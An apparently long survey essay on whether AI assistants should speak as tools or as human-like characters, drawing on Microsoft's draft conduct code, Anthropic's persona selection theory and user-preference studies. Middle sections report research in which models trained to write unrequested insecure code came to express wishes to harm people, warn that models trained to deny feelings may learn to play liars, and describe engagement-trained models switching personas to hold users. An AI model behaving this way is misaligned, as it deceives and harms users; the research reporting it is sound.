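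Another objection is that an assistant that sounds like a woman and apologizes every time it is insulted could reinforce the idea that women should serve. In *Mirages* (2023), a review of human-like features in dialogue systems, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues warn that designers often give these systems a subservient role and a female voice or name. Presenting the assistant as a tool avoids this problem because a tool, such as a spreadsheet, doesn't resemble a servant. A character with some self-respect could avoid it too, so the objection applies more to servile characters than to characters in general.

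### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, turns much of Suleyman's view into rules for future models. Microsoft does not want its models to be people, imitate consciousness, or claim feelings, intrinsic preferences or rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*.

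Microsoft also takes a side on the question that Suleyman called a distraction. It asserts that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the company as "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status. Suleyman has called it "really, really dangerous" to put such speculation in a document that shapes how a model describes itself, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation 'Dangerous'* (2026).

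Under the draft, models should also discourage excessive dependence and emotional attachment. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a planned set of tests for 15 basic behaviours. One test checks whether the model makes clear that it is artificial when a user looks for an emotional bond. Microsoft's own MAI-Thinking-1 model wrote the sample conversations. Such a test can show whether a model discloses what it is, but not whether real users become less attached to it. Microsoft acknowledges that how to measure human wellbeing well is still an open problem.

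Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the draft code. It invited public comments for six weeks and plans to use a revised version from 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). The code ranks above operators' policies, which rank above users' instructions. Operators and users can customise a model's behaviour but cannot override the code's absolute constraints or requirements for human control. The constraints that Help Net Security lists concern harms such as weapons and mass surveillance, so an operator might still be able to give a model a name and a cheerful voice. It is less clear whether a user could ask for a companion that says it has missed her.

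If she couldn't, the company would be overruling her taste, and it would need a good reason. Suleyman's reason is that tone can affect people outside the conversation. If millions of assistants claim to suffer, the resulting politics will affect even people who never use one. But this argument depends on whether AI systems can suffer, a question he sets aside. If they could, people who campaigned for their welfare would not be making a mistake. Microsoft also has an interest in the answer, since it sells these systems and would lose money if the law gave them rights.

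### How training might select a character

Anthropic's researchers argue that developers can't remove a model's human-like manner as easily as a programmer could once delete the word "I". In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a theory of where this manner comes from, and credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

The process begins in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. Much of that text is by or about people, so predicting it accurately requires some representation of what those people want and how they talk. For example, one of Anthropic's pretrained models worked on a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, a model needs to represent David's ambition as well as the rules of grammar. By the end of pretraining,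 it can write as a vast range of characters, including real people, fictional robots and earlier chatbots.

Engineers then give the model a script with two roles, a user and an "Assistant", and have it write the Assistant's lines. This produces a rudimentary assistant even without further training, especially if the script opens with a few sample conversations. At this stage the Assistant is another character whose lines the model predicts.

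According to the theory, the later stages of training refine this character rather than replace it with a different kind of thing. Marks and colleagues suggest asking, for each training example, what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, including in situations the example doesn't cover.

In its strictest form, the theory treats training as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

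$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{reply}) \propto P(\text{character}) \times P(\text{reply} \mid \text{character})$$

Suppose a developer trains the model to give the coffee seller the impersonal report, and three characters could be speaking. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of writing the report | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly mentor | 60% | 2% | 7% |
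| Professional analyst | 30% | 30% | 56% |
| Indifferent official | 10% | 60% | 37% |

The developer wanted the analyst and mostly got that character, but the indifferent official's share also rose from 10% to 37%. The official may not bother to mention a missing pitch fee next time. On this theory, a flat voice also belongs to a character and can bring traits that nobody chose.

Giving an assistant a warm voice can also give it traits its developer did not plan. *LLMs roleplay characters* reports that Claude once named *The Godfather* as its favourite film and presented itself as a philosophy professor living in San Francisco. Anthropic had asked only for general traits such as kindness, curiosity and concern for the vulnerable, and the model added the specific details.

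### Evidence for the theory

The best evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training had surprisingly broad effects. When researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when they trained a model on much the same code but changed the requests to ask for the flaws. The theory explains both results, because someone who sabotages code without being asked is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes flawed code on request is only following instructions. In another experiment, after researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

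Researchers have also found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much it is behaving like the Assistant. The same direction exists before the model is trained to be an assistant, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations can push a model away from its usual position along this direction, and it then behaves less like an assistant. A user who talks about her troubles may therefore change the character she is talking to, whatever tone the developer intended.

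Critics doubt how much the theory predicts. In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter argued that supporters could just as easily have explained a model that learned to write insecure code and stayed friendly, because most people who write such code are careless, not malicious. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training data looked deliberate, and that nobody could have explained a failure of the bird experiment in this way. The commenter disputed the first point but conceded that the bird experiment was harder to explain away. The theory would be more convincing if its supporters predicted results before experiments were run.

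The case against a flat voice is also an extrapolation, since these experiments concern flawed code and bird names. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a model on the same facts, with the facts hedged for one copy and written as impersonal reports for the other, then comparing how honest and careful the copies were on unrelated tasks.

Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict Bayesian version is too strong. They accept that later training can teach a model things that don't belong to any character from pretraining, and that more of this training could weaken the theory. They did not notice this happening during 2025, although developers greatly increased such training that year.

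### Training a model to deny feelings

The theory matters most for Suleyman's proposal when a developer trains a model to deny having feelings. Models often express frustration or pleasure without any training aimed at producing them. Marks and colleagues list four ways for a developer to respond:

- Train the model to state that it has no emotions and to express as little as possible.
- Find out which emotional expressions users like best, and train for those.
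- Interfere as little as possible.
- Give the model a fixed answer about its emotions, which states that the matter is unclear and that developers trained it to reply this way.

They don't know which is best, but warn that training a model to be emotionless could backfire. The model has learned from human writing that characters who talk like people usually have feelings. It may therefore represent the Assistant as having feelings and lying about them, and a character who lies about this may lie about other things.

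The same reasoning suggests a problem with training on users' preferences. If users like an assistant that is always eager, and a developer penalises every sign of frustration, the model could learn to play someone who fakes enthusiasm. The model's emotional expressions would not be authentic if developers interfered as little as possible, either. Marks and colleagues expect they would mostly imitate what was common in the training data, especially the manner of earlier chatbots, so past developers' choices would set the tone by accident.

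*Do we have to train AI as a creature* quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who says that developers who train models to present themselves as mere tools are training them "to lie to us and lie to themselves". He considers Claude more trustworthy than GPT-5.2, which he found deceptive about its lack of preferences. But Anthropic and OpenAI train their models differently in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that tool-like training caused the difference.

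Microsoft could answer that if a model has no feelings, it is telling the truth when it denies having them. Dalrymple's charge of lying does depend on whether the model has feelings. The theory's warning applies either way, because even a true denial could teach a model to play a liar if all the text it was trained on suggests that such a speaker would have feelings.

But the theory also suggests a solution. Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, especially to teach traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off. They cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to pretraining made the finished assistant behave better. Microsoft could use the same method with stories about reliable software that has no feelings and honestly says so. A model trained on enough of them might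 treat the denial as a plain fact about the character. Whether this would work is unknown, but nothing in the theory rules it out.

### Unavoidable, useful, or fit to show

People who defend presenting the assistant as a character may argue that a character is unavoidable, that it is useful, or that developers should show it to users. Each claim needs different evidence.

The claim that a character is unavoidable is about how models work. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, says the company wouldn't know "how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like". It also acknowledges that Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, so Claude's warmth is at least partly a choice. Marks and colleagues also report that models draw on what they have learned about chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa and about computer-controlled characters in video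 games. Some character may be unavoidable, but it needn't be warm or closely resemble a human.

In *Giving LLMs a personality is just good engineering*, Goedecke argues that developers benefit from giving a model a character. He says a pretrained model can produce insecure code and racist rants as readily as good advice, and a personality steers it towards the helpful parts of what it has learned. He was replying to the writer Nathan Beacom, who wants Anthropic to stop using a human name for its model and to present it as a statistical tool. Goedecke guesses that a less human version of Claude would quickly become less capable, but he offers no test of this. After readers objected, he agreed that some models, such as Kimi-K2 and OpenAI's Codex line for programming, are more tool-like than others, but he maintains that even these act like a person because they converse, offer opinions and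 suggest what to do.

Neither claim shows that users should see the character. A novelist may have to imagine an accountant in detail to write convincing accounts for a plot, but the reader may see only the accounts. Similarly, a model could draw on a careful, concerned adviser to find the gaps in the coffee seller's plan, and the product could show her only "Pitch fee: missing". How the model finds the gaps doesn't affect whether "I'm worried" would help, mislead or irritate her. Whether to show it depends on what she likes, what is good for her and who has the right to decide.

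Hiding the character behind an impersonal default voice need not be dishonest, because the model can leave out "I'm worried" without stating "I have no concerns." Marks and colleagues draw a similar distinction for a model that has to keep its instructions confidential. It can truthfully decline to reveal them, whereas training it to claim ignorance might teach it to play a liar. The developer can also ask for an impersonal voice in the instructions that accompany each training example. By the logic of the code experiment, an impersonal report written on request would be weak evidence of an indifferent character, since a friendly mentor would write one too if asked.

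A better argument for presenting the assistant as a character is that the character may affect what the model writes even when it isn't writing as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was tossing a coin to choose the model's next task, either a maths problem about dice (heads) or a script for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model had to predict the user's next word, not reply as the Assistant, but it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model usually chose the two about equally often. So the Assistant's preferences, or something like them, influenced text written in the user's voice.

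If an assistant has preferences that could affect its advice, users have an interest in knowing about them. A developer could describe them in a public document, as Anthropic does in its constitution, and still give the assistant an impersonal style. A chatty voice is also an unreliable way to disclose them, because it may suggest traits that the model lacks.

If human-like wording harms people, that is a reason to change the wording, but it doesn't show that developers can build a capable model without giving it a character. *Do we have to train AI as a creature* ends by leaving open whether character training produces more honest models, but its author, who runs workshops on healthy uses of technology, wants people to keep thinking of AI as a tool. Developers could train a model to have a character and still present it as a tool, as long as the product doesn't have to display everything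 that went into its training.

### What "tool" means

Some of this dispute comes from different uses of the word "tool". In the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI called its assistant "fundamentally a tool" and also described its default style as warm. These descriptions are compatible because OpenAI was using "tool" to describe the assistant's purpose, which was to give users and developers more power to do what they want.

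The blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* accepts that the assistant was fundamentally a tool at the time, but objects that OpenAI cannot make this permanently true by saying so. The objection is about what future systems will be able to do, and it would apply regardless of their writing style.

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, uses "tool" in a different sense. In the interview *A New Kind of Entity*, she describes people who want models to be "more tool-like", by which she means that a model should defer fully to users or operators instead of taking on human virtues and making its own judgments. She considers this a serious disagreement. It is largely independent of tone, since a completely obedient assistant could have a charming voice and one that refuses harmful requests on principle could do so briefly and impersonally.

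These distinctions matter when developers ask people whether they want an assistant to be a tool. One person may say yes because she dislikes small talk, another because she wants to stay in control, and a third because she fears her son will fall in love with a chatbot. An impersonal default would satisfy the person who dislikes small talk, but the one who wants control might be happy with a warm assistant that does as she asks.

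### Designs in between

A developer could give the assistant a stable character without having it claim feelings. It might answer the coffee seller with "The plan doesn't work yet. Three in four passengers would have to buy a coffee every day, and the pitch fee is missing. Which of those do you want to fix first?" If it always gave the verdict first and ended with a practical question, she would come to recognise its manner without it ever saying it was worried or excited. This could be acceptable to some people who like a familiar adviser and some who dislike false sympathy. If she asked whether it cared about her, Anthropic's researchers might consider having it always answer that this is unclear, while Microsoft's draft suggests it should simply say no.

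This design would remove explicit claims but could still give the impression of a person. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, warns that natural language, memory and empathy may each be useful alone but together "create a seemingly conscious AI". An assistant that remembers the coffee van for six months and asks how the first week went may seem to care, even if it never uses the word "I".

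An assistant could also use different voices for different tasks, such as an impersonal report for a business plan and a warmer voice for help with a eulogy. Assistants already do some of this. *Walkthrough of Anthropomorphic Features in AI Assistant Tools* (2025), an exploratory study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, elicited a wide variety of human-like roles by giving the chatbots different kinds of task. Matching the voice to the task should reduce some disagreements, because fewer people want jokes in a tax calculation than in a birthday card. It wouldn't settle the coffee seller's case, where people disagree about the right tone for the same task.

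How the assistant chooses a voice also matters. Marks and colleagues describe how a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters has this aim. A lonely user could end up with the most flattering voice available without anyone choosing it for her. A developer can reduce this risk by tying the voice to the task or to the user's explicit request, and by not rewarding the model for longer conversations.

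The most radical option is to give up conversation. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots give users an illusion of control, and recommends more systems that don't rely on natural language and AI built into other products as modular infrastructure. The coffee seller could enter her figures in a planning program that highlights the forecast in red and adds an empty row for the pitch fee. Nobody would mistake the program for a friend, and it would contain few pleasantries for people to disagree about. But she could not ask it an unexpected question, such as whether to try a different station, unless its designers had planned for it. The designers would still have to choose whether to label her plan "Not viable" or "Needs work".

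## What people choose between more and less human-like wording

Researchers have tested whether people prefer more or less human-like answers from chatbots, and the results seem to conflict. People comparing two written answers choose the less human-like one slightly more often, but most people who have just chatted with an assistant say they would like a more human-like assistant.

### "She said" or "it said"

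Comparing thousands of answers requires a number for how human-like each one sounds. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, built theirs on the observation that some sentences read naturally after "she said" and others don't. They place an answer, *s*, after three short openings and use GPT-2 to calculate how probable each resulting text is. The score is

$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

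A score of zero means that a person and an "it" are equally likely to be the speaker, and a positive score means that a person is more likely. "Hello!" scores above zero because, in the writing GPT-2 learned from, people say hello far more often than things do. A string of computer code scores below zero. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters. The hedged answer to the coffee seller is 290 characters long, so all of it counts, but many chatbot answers are much longer, and their scores reflect only how they begin.

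To check the measure, four students who knew the project labelled 60 chatbot outputs and 60 web texts as human-like or not. They agreed substantially (kappa above 0.6), and the texts they called human-like scored higher on average.

Human-likeness scores tend to be higher for text with "I", other pronouns and warm language, and lower for text that is long or uses long words and analytic language. The score also has a correlation of 0.87 with a related measure of social closeness, which compares openings such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said", so it barely separates sounding human from sounding close. It also correlates with feminine wording (0.47) and low-status wording (0.80), which gives some numerical support to the worry that servile assistants reinforce stereotypes about women.

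### A small gap in five datasets

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples from five preference datasets. In all five, the preferred answers were less human-like on average than the rejected answers to the same requests. The gap was widest in PRISM, which contains the choices of about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Preferred answers there averaged 0.04 and rejected ones 0.08. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two figures, but its conclusion makes clear which is which.) Undoing the logarithm gives ratios of 1.04 and 1.08, so the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like. If we read those ratios as odds, the chance that a person is speaking is 51% for the preferred answers and 52% for the rejected ones.

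For greetings in PRISM, by contrast, the preferred replies were 3% more human-like, though the difference was not significant. This may be because a less human-like greeting can sound curt. The researchers also sorted requests in another dataset, from the website Chatbot Arena, into ten topics. The preferred answers were less human-like even for life advice and creative writing, and the gap was significant for every topic except maths.

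In PRISM, race, gender, age and familiarity with language models did not explain why some people preferred warmer language than others. Two women of the same age can still have opposite tastes.

Several problems make it hard to conclude from these results that people dislike human-like wording. With so many examples, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. One of the five datasets, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by an AI model, so it can't show what users prefer. Another, SHP, does not consist of requests to a language model. Length may also contribute to the difference, because answers that score low for human-like wording tend to be longer, and some raters reward detail.

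The most serious problem is that many pairs came from two different models, all of them now old, and one was often simply better. In one pair, a user asks "how old are you?" The rejected answer gives an age of 30, and the preferred one explains that the model is an AI without a physical form. In another, the user asks about the legalisation of weed. The rejected answer is a reminiscence about Colorado, while the preferred one is about legalisation. A rater could reject both losing answers as false or useless without minding a human-like tone.

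### One model and its less chatty version

A fairer test compares two versions of the same model. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 500 pairs of answers in which raters had preferred the less human-like one. The new version left out many of the original's pleasantries and follow-up questions. They then picked 500 requests on which the two versions differed noticeably in tone, and three people compared the answers to each. They recruited 492 participants across a pilot and the full study, all in the United States.

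The less human-like version won on 40% of the requests (about 200) and the original on 36% (about 180). The difference is not statistically significant, since a gap at least that large would occur about one time in three if raters had no preference overall. The split was 44% to 35% on requests from PRISM and 38% to 37% on requests from UltraFeedback.

The less human-like version may have had an advantage unrelated to tone. All 500 of its training examples were answers that people or an AI judge had preferred, so it could have learned to be better in other ways. People compared it with the original model. Comparing it with the control version, which the researchers had trained on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs, would have been more informative.

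The written comments are more revealing than the totals. Some participants chose the original response because it was "more human and friendly" or felt less robotic. Others found the same manner excessive. When the original response to a question about why the sky is blue began by praising the question, one participant complained of "bestie vibes". When a parent wanted help telling a five-year-old about a death in the family, the original response said it was sorry, and a participant objected because AI models "do not feel things". Some people would want an assistant to say that anyway, as many would want a friend to.

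Several participants preferred the less human-like version for reasons that had little to do with how human it sounded, such as finding it less wordy, more to the point or more detailed. When a user said that abortion was murder and asked for the model's thoughts, the original replied that it was not a medical professional and asked what the user thought. The other version set out both sides, so the choice was between a response that answered the question and one that did not.

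People's reactions also depend on how developers remove a human-like tone. When the researchers only instructed a model to sound less human, people disliked the results and found them "mechanical" or "robotic". Training on examples produced more natural prose. A developer who tested only a crude instruction might therefore conclude that users want a character, when in fact they disliked the bad writing.

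Automated test scores can also reflect tone rather than quality. RewardBench measures whether a model recognises the better of two answers. The less human-like version scored 0.70 overall, compared with 0.65 for the original, but on one set of easy chat comparisons it scored 0.12, compared with 0.91 for the original and 0.22 for the control. In the chat sets, answers that open with something like "Sure, I can help with that!" tend to be the correct choice. In one maths set, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. Developers who select models by these scores are therefore also adopting the test makers' preferences about tone.

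### What people cut to make a text less human

Using a single score means assuming that people agree on what sounds human. To check this, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, recruited 350 English speakers in the United States in July 2024 and gave each person four exchanges between a user and a chatbot. Participants highlighted whatever seemed human-like, rated the text, gave reasons and then rewrote it to be less human-like. Two people worked on each of the 700 exchanges.

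At least one of the two people judging each text found human-like behaviour in about 80% of the texts. Two people who each independently saw it in only 55% of texts would produce the same figure, so it doesn't show near-universal agreement. The most common reason was that the text suggested feelings or opinions (46% of texts), followed by social skills (42%), the ability to think (40%), a sense of self (38%) and physical actions (18%). Some participants also saw mistakes as human, and corrected a text's grammar to make it more machine-like.

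The researchers sorted the edits into 28 types, 13 of which they had not found in earlier research. Participants cut "I", as expected, but also "we", direct advice, unrequested explanations and stock customer-service phrases. They sometimes made opposite edits. They removed expressions of uncertainty from some texts because being unsure suggests having a mind, and added them to others so that the system would not seem to hold an opinion. They also deleted polite phrases that sounded like a call centre, but made rude answers more polite.

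So two people who both ask for a less human-like assistant could want opposite edits, such as deleting or adding "perhaps" in the coffee seller's feedback. Even when a chatbot discloses that it is an AI, it can still sound human. One participant changed a chatbot's claim that it was a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 to say that it was a "young AI" in those years, which still implies that the software had a childhood.

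Afterwards, participants said whether they liked human-like text. Many found it more natural, easier to deal with and more entertaining. Many also worried about deception and dependence, and some called it "creepy" or "dystopian". Since they had just spent a quarter of an hour looking for human-like features, they may have been more alert to them than ordinary users.

### An assistant that types beside the writer

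Behaviour can make software seem human even when its wording stays the same. For Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, 48 people wrote a short opinion piece about smartphones with help from an AI editor. The editor always offered the same kinds of suggestion, but it behaved in three ways, and 16 people used each version for the main task:

- It waited until the writer asked for suggestions.
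- It made suggestions unprompted while the person was writing.
- It made suggestions unprompted and also had a cursor, which wandered through the text and typed each suggestion letter by letter.

Everyone then tried the other two versions on shorter tasks and discussed all three in an interview.

On a questionnaire about the editor as a partner, the version that waited scored 76.3 on average, the one that interrupted scored 64.7, and the one with a cursor scored 77.4. People liked the most machine-like and the most human-like versions about equally, and the one in between least. The cursor seems to have helped because writers could see where the editor was working. It also made some of them feel watched, hurried or judged, and one said it was as if somebody else were reading the text. Another participant enjoyed the sense of connection. Most participants regarded the editor as a tool that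 didn't need to resemble a person.

The groups were small, the sessions lasted an hour, and Yin and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. Interruption could also explain the dip in the middle, because an editor that breaks a writer's train of thought is annoying however human it seems. But the unease is still relevant to tone, because if an assistant seems like a person, some users will feel that a person is judging their work. The coffee seller may not want that while her plan is half finished.

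### When people ask for more

The clearest evidence of a preference for more human-like AI comes from a study in ten countries. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 76.2% said they would prefer an AI more human-like than the one they had just used.

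When participants explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. A person who asks for a more human-like assistant may want one that understands what they say, and may not care whether it says it is happy to help. If so, much of the conflict with the results on written answers disappears, because the measure built on "she said" and "it said" captures pronouns and friendliness but not understanding.

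In a second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries each used one of four versions of the chatbot. The most human-like had a name, used emojis and casual language, varied its speed, and showed empathy and interest in the user. People wrote more messages to it than to the plainest version, but they did not report trusting it more or entrust it with more points in a game where the points had real value.

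The overall figures combined opposite reactions from different countries. Brazilian participants trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again when its design was human-like. Japanese participants who got the name, emojis and casual style without the added empathy trusted it less and were less keen to return. With about 100 people per version in each country, these differences are tentative, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about any one country. Still, the differences suggest that a result from American raters, such as the 40% and 36%, may not apply elsewhere.

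People probably want warmth most when they seek emotional support. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text chat, so many did not get the one they wanted. Human and AI partners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The AI received higher ratings than the human partners only among participants who had chosen the AI.

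The experiments show that people judge support partly by whether it comes from the source they wanted. If an experimenter gives everyone the same sympathetic chatbot and reports one average, that average mixes the reactions of people who wanted to confide in software with those of people who didn't. The experiments can't show whether warm wording works better than neutral wording, because both partners were meant to be warm.

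People also like being agreed with, which is easy to mistake for liking warmth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic assistant (one that tells users what they want to hear), a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant. They tended to say it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging assistant often valued its objectivity.

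### What the public says about chatbots' feelings

People surveyed outside a conversation are more sceptical of human-like wording. The AI Security Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?* analysed 1,498 responses to a March 2024 poll of British adults. Of the respondents, 61% opposed chatbots expressing emotions such as joy or loneliness, and 19% approved. But 52% had no objection to the phrase "happy to help", while 26% objected. On tone, 48% were glad that AI systems were rather stiff and formal, and 22% preferred something more informal.

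The survey is old, and about a third of the respondents had never used a chatbot. Those who had were less bothered by phrases such as "I think", and people under 40 were much less bothered by swearing and slang. Opinions may have changed as more people have used chatbots. The distinction people draw between a polite phrase and a claim to be lonely may last longer, because it doesn't depend on how well the software works. It also fits the American raters' comments: some liked a friendly manner, while others objected when a model said it was sorry.

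Experiments that vary how much personality an assistant expresses suggest that people prefer a moderate amount. Rahman and Desai (2025), in *Vibe Check*, had 150 people plan a trip with an assistant that expressed little, moderate or strong personality. The moderate version scored higher than the least expressive on all six measures, including enjoyment and trust, and higher than the most expressive on perceived intelligence and likeability. According to Infobae's *Qué tipo de personalidad en los chatbots prefieren los usuarios* (2026), when asked about culture in Manhattan, the least expressive version listed a few options, while the most expressive gushed about a cultural playground. Desai thinks people disliked the most expressive version because it was trying too hard to be human.

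In this experiment, the researchers raised or lowered five traits together, including conscientiousness, so the least expressive assistant may also have seemed careless. Participants also rated an assistant higher when its personality resembled their own, which suggests that the best level differs from person to person.

If most people like a moderate amount of warmth, whether they want more or less of it will depend on how warm the assistant already is. On a scale from 0 to 10, someone whose ideal is 5 will want less warmth from an assistant at 7 and more from one at 3. Llama-3, which praised a question about the colour of the sky, may have been warmer than many people like. The chatbot in the ten-country study had instructions not to claim human traits, and may have been less warm than many people like.

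### Four weeks of the same assistant

Almost all of these results come from a single sitting. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They made five versions of the assistant by adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences. Each participant used only one version.

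In the first session, people found the warm versions, which sought a relationship with the user, 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold versions, which avoided one. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, as people gradually tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. The moderately warm version was the most popular, and the warmest one put people off.

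A developer who relied on the first session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Kirk and colleagues point out that ordinary preference data has this weakness because raters judge isolated exchanges. The error need not always favour warmth. Daily users could tire of a joke that charmed them once, or come to like a plain style that seemed cold at first. The study also lasted only four weeks, while people may keep an assistant for months or years. Its participants had agreed to return every weekday, whereas a dissatisfied user can leave.

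Using an AI assistant can also change what people want. Shi and colleagues report a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to an AI every day. Those who had personal conversations became more inclined to discuss personal matters with an AI and less inclined to do so with people. Conversations on impersonal subjects did not have this effect. If an assistant's manner encourages users to confide in it, a later survey of their preferences will partly measure the influence of that manner.

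### When the average is close to even

Like the 60–40 vote for warmer replies, a result such as 40% to 36% could hide two opposed groups. We can't tell from the votes on each request, because raters with no preference could agree as often as raters from two opposed groups. If every rater tossed a coin, three raters would all make the same choice on a quarter of the requests. The same would be true if half of the raters always preferred the human-like answer, half never did, and three were picked at random for each request.

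The near-tie in the comparison by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky could conceal two camps with opposite tastes. Counting how many participants chose consistently would show whether it does, and would require no new raters. Each participant judged five pairs. Someone choosing by coin toss would pick the same kind of wording all five times in one case in 16, whereas someone with a fixed taste would do so every time. Real people would fall in between, since the content of the answers matters too.

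The popularity of moderate warmth is similarly ambiguous. If half of users wanted plain answers and half wanted very warm ones, a level in between could get the best average rating, just as 5.6 was the best compromise between raters who wanted 8 and raters who wanted 2.

Neither the trip-planning experiment nor the four-week trial can rule this out, because each participant used only one version. The trial does show that people who start out liking an assistant equally can diverge over time. Over the month, liking rose for about 59% of participants and fell for about 41%, while the averages for the warm and cold versions changed by less than a fifth of a point per session. To find out whether people share a taste for moderate warmth, researchers would have to have each participant use several versions, each long enough for the novelty to wear off. Without that evidence, a developer who builds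 one moderately warm assistant may be choosing a default that neither half of its users would pick.

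## Letting each user set the tone

If half of an assistant's users want plain answers and half want very warm ones, the developer could set the tone for each user instead of choosing one in between. To do that, it has to find out what each user wants. It can ask them, study how they write, keep notes on earlier conversations, or learn from their choices between replies.

### Menus and written instructions

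When a user picks a style from a menu, the product adds a description of that style to the text the model receives. The model itself doesn't change, and it follows the description like any other instruction. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes part of the description behind ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" style. The company instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to avoid "the trap of self-seriousness".

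Users can also write their own instructions, which the product adds in the same way. Since July 15, 2026, people on most of ChatGPT's paid plans have been able to write up to 5,000 characters, up from 1,500, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The coffee seller might write "Give me the verdict first. Be polite, but don't soften the numbers." She can ask for politeness and directness separately this way, whereas a preset style bundles several traits. If she picked a playful style to avoid stiff wording, she might also get jokes about her savings.

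This method needs no information beyond the user's own request, and she can read and change what she wrote. But she has to know the option exists and be able to describe what she wants. When Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues asked people to make chatbot answers less human-like, some deleted expressions of doubt and others added them, so a model could follow the instruction "sound less human" and still not give the user what she wanted.

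A change of style may also change the content. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a less warm answer should be as long and complete as before. But OpenAI's own sample answers to a request for job interview tips differ in substance. The less warm one mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics, while the warmer one opens with "You've got this" and leaves both out. These are short illustrations rather than test results, but the same comparison across many real requests would show what content users lose when they choose a warmer style.

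### Inferring a taste from someone's writing

A system could spare the user this effort by studying how she writes. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, tested this with 20 employees of one large organisation. They wanted an AI to write workplace messages on a person's behalf, so it had to sound like that person.

Each participant exported 90 days of meeting transcripts and chat messages. A language model searched them for examples of 23 traits, such as humour and conciseness, and used the examples to rate the person from 1 to 5 on 92 statements like "I like to talk a lot". Participants rated themselves on the same statements. The two sets of ratings matched exactly 23.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random ratings, and differed by 1.39 points on average. The model was better at identifying which of a person's traits were relatively strong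 or weak, but the correlation was still only 0.39.

Some of the errors came from taking words literally. The model treated a sarcastic remark as sentimental and a project manager's talk of risks as personal worry. It also mistook duties for personality, since anyone who has to run a meeting will look dominant in the transcript. But after seeing the evidence, participants moved their own ratings at least part of the way towards the model's in about 18% of reviews.

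The researchers then had a model write replies for ten workplace situations, and participants ranked three unlabelled replies to each. One reply used the inferred profile and examples of the participant's behaviour, one used the participant's questionnaire answers, and one used no personal information. Participants ranked the profile-based reply first 42.5% of the time, the generic one 32.5% and the questionnaire-based one 25%. When they rated how well the replies matched their style, the profile-based ones averaged 3.33 out of 5 and the generic ones 3.09, a small gain given that the profiles drew on three months of private messages.

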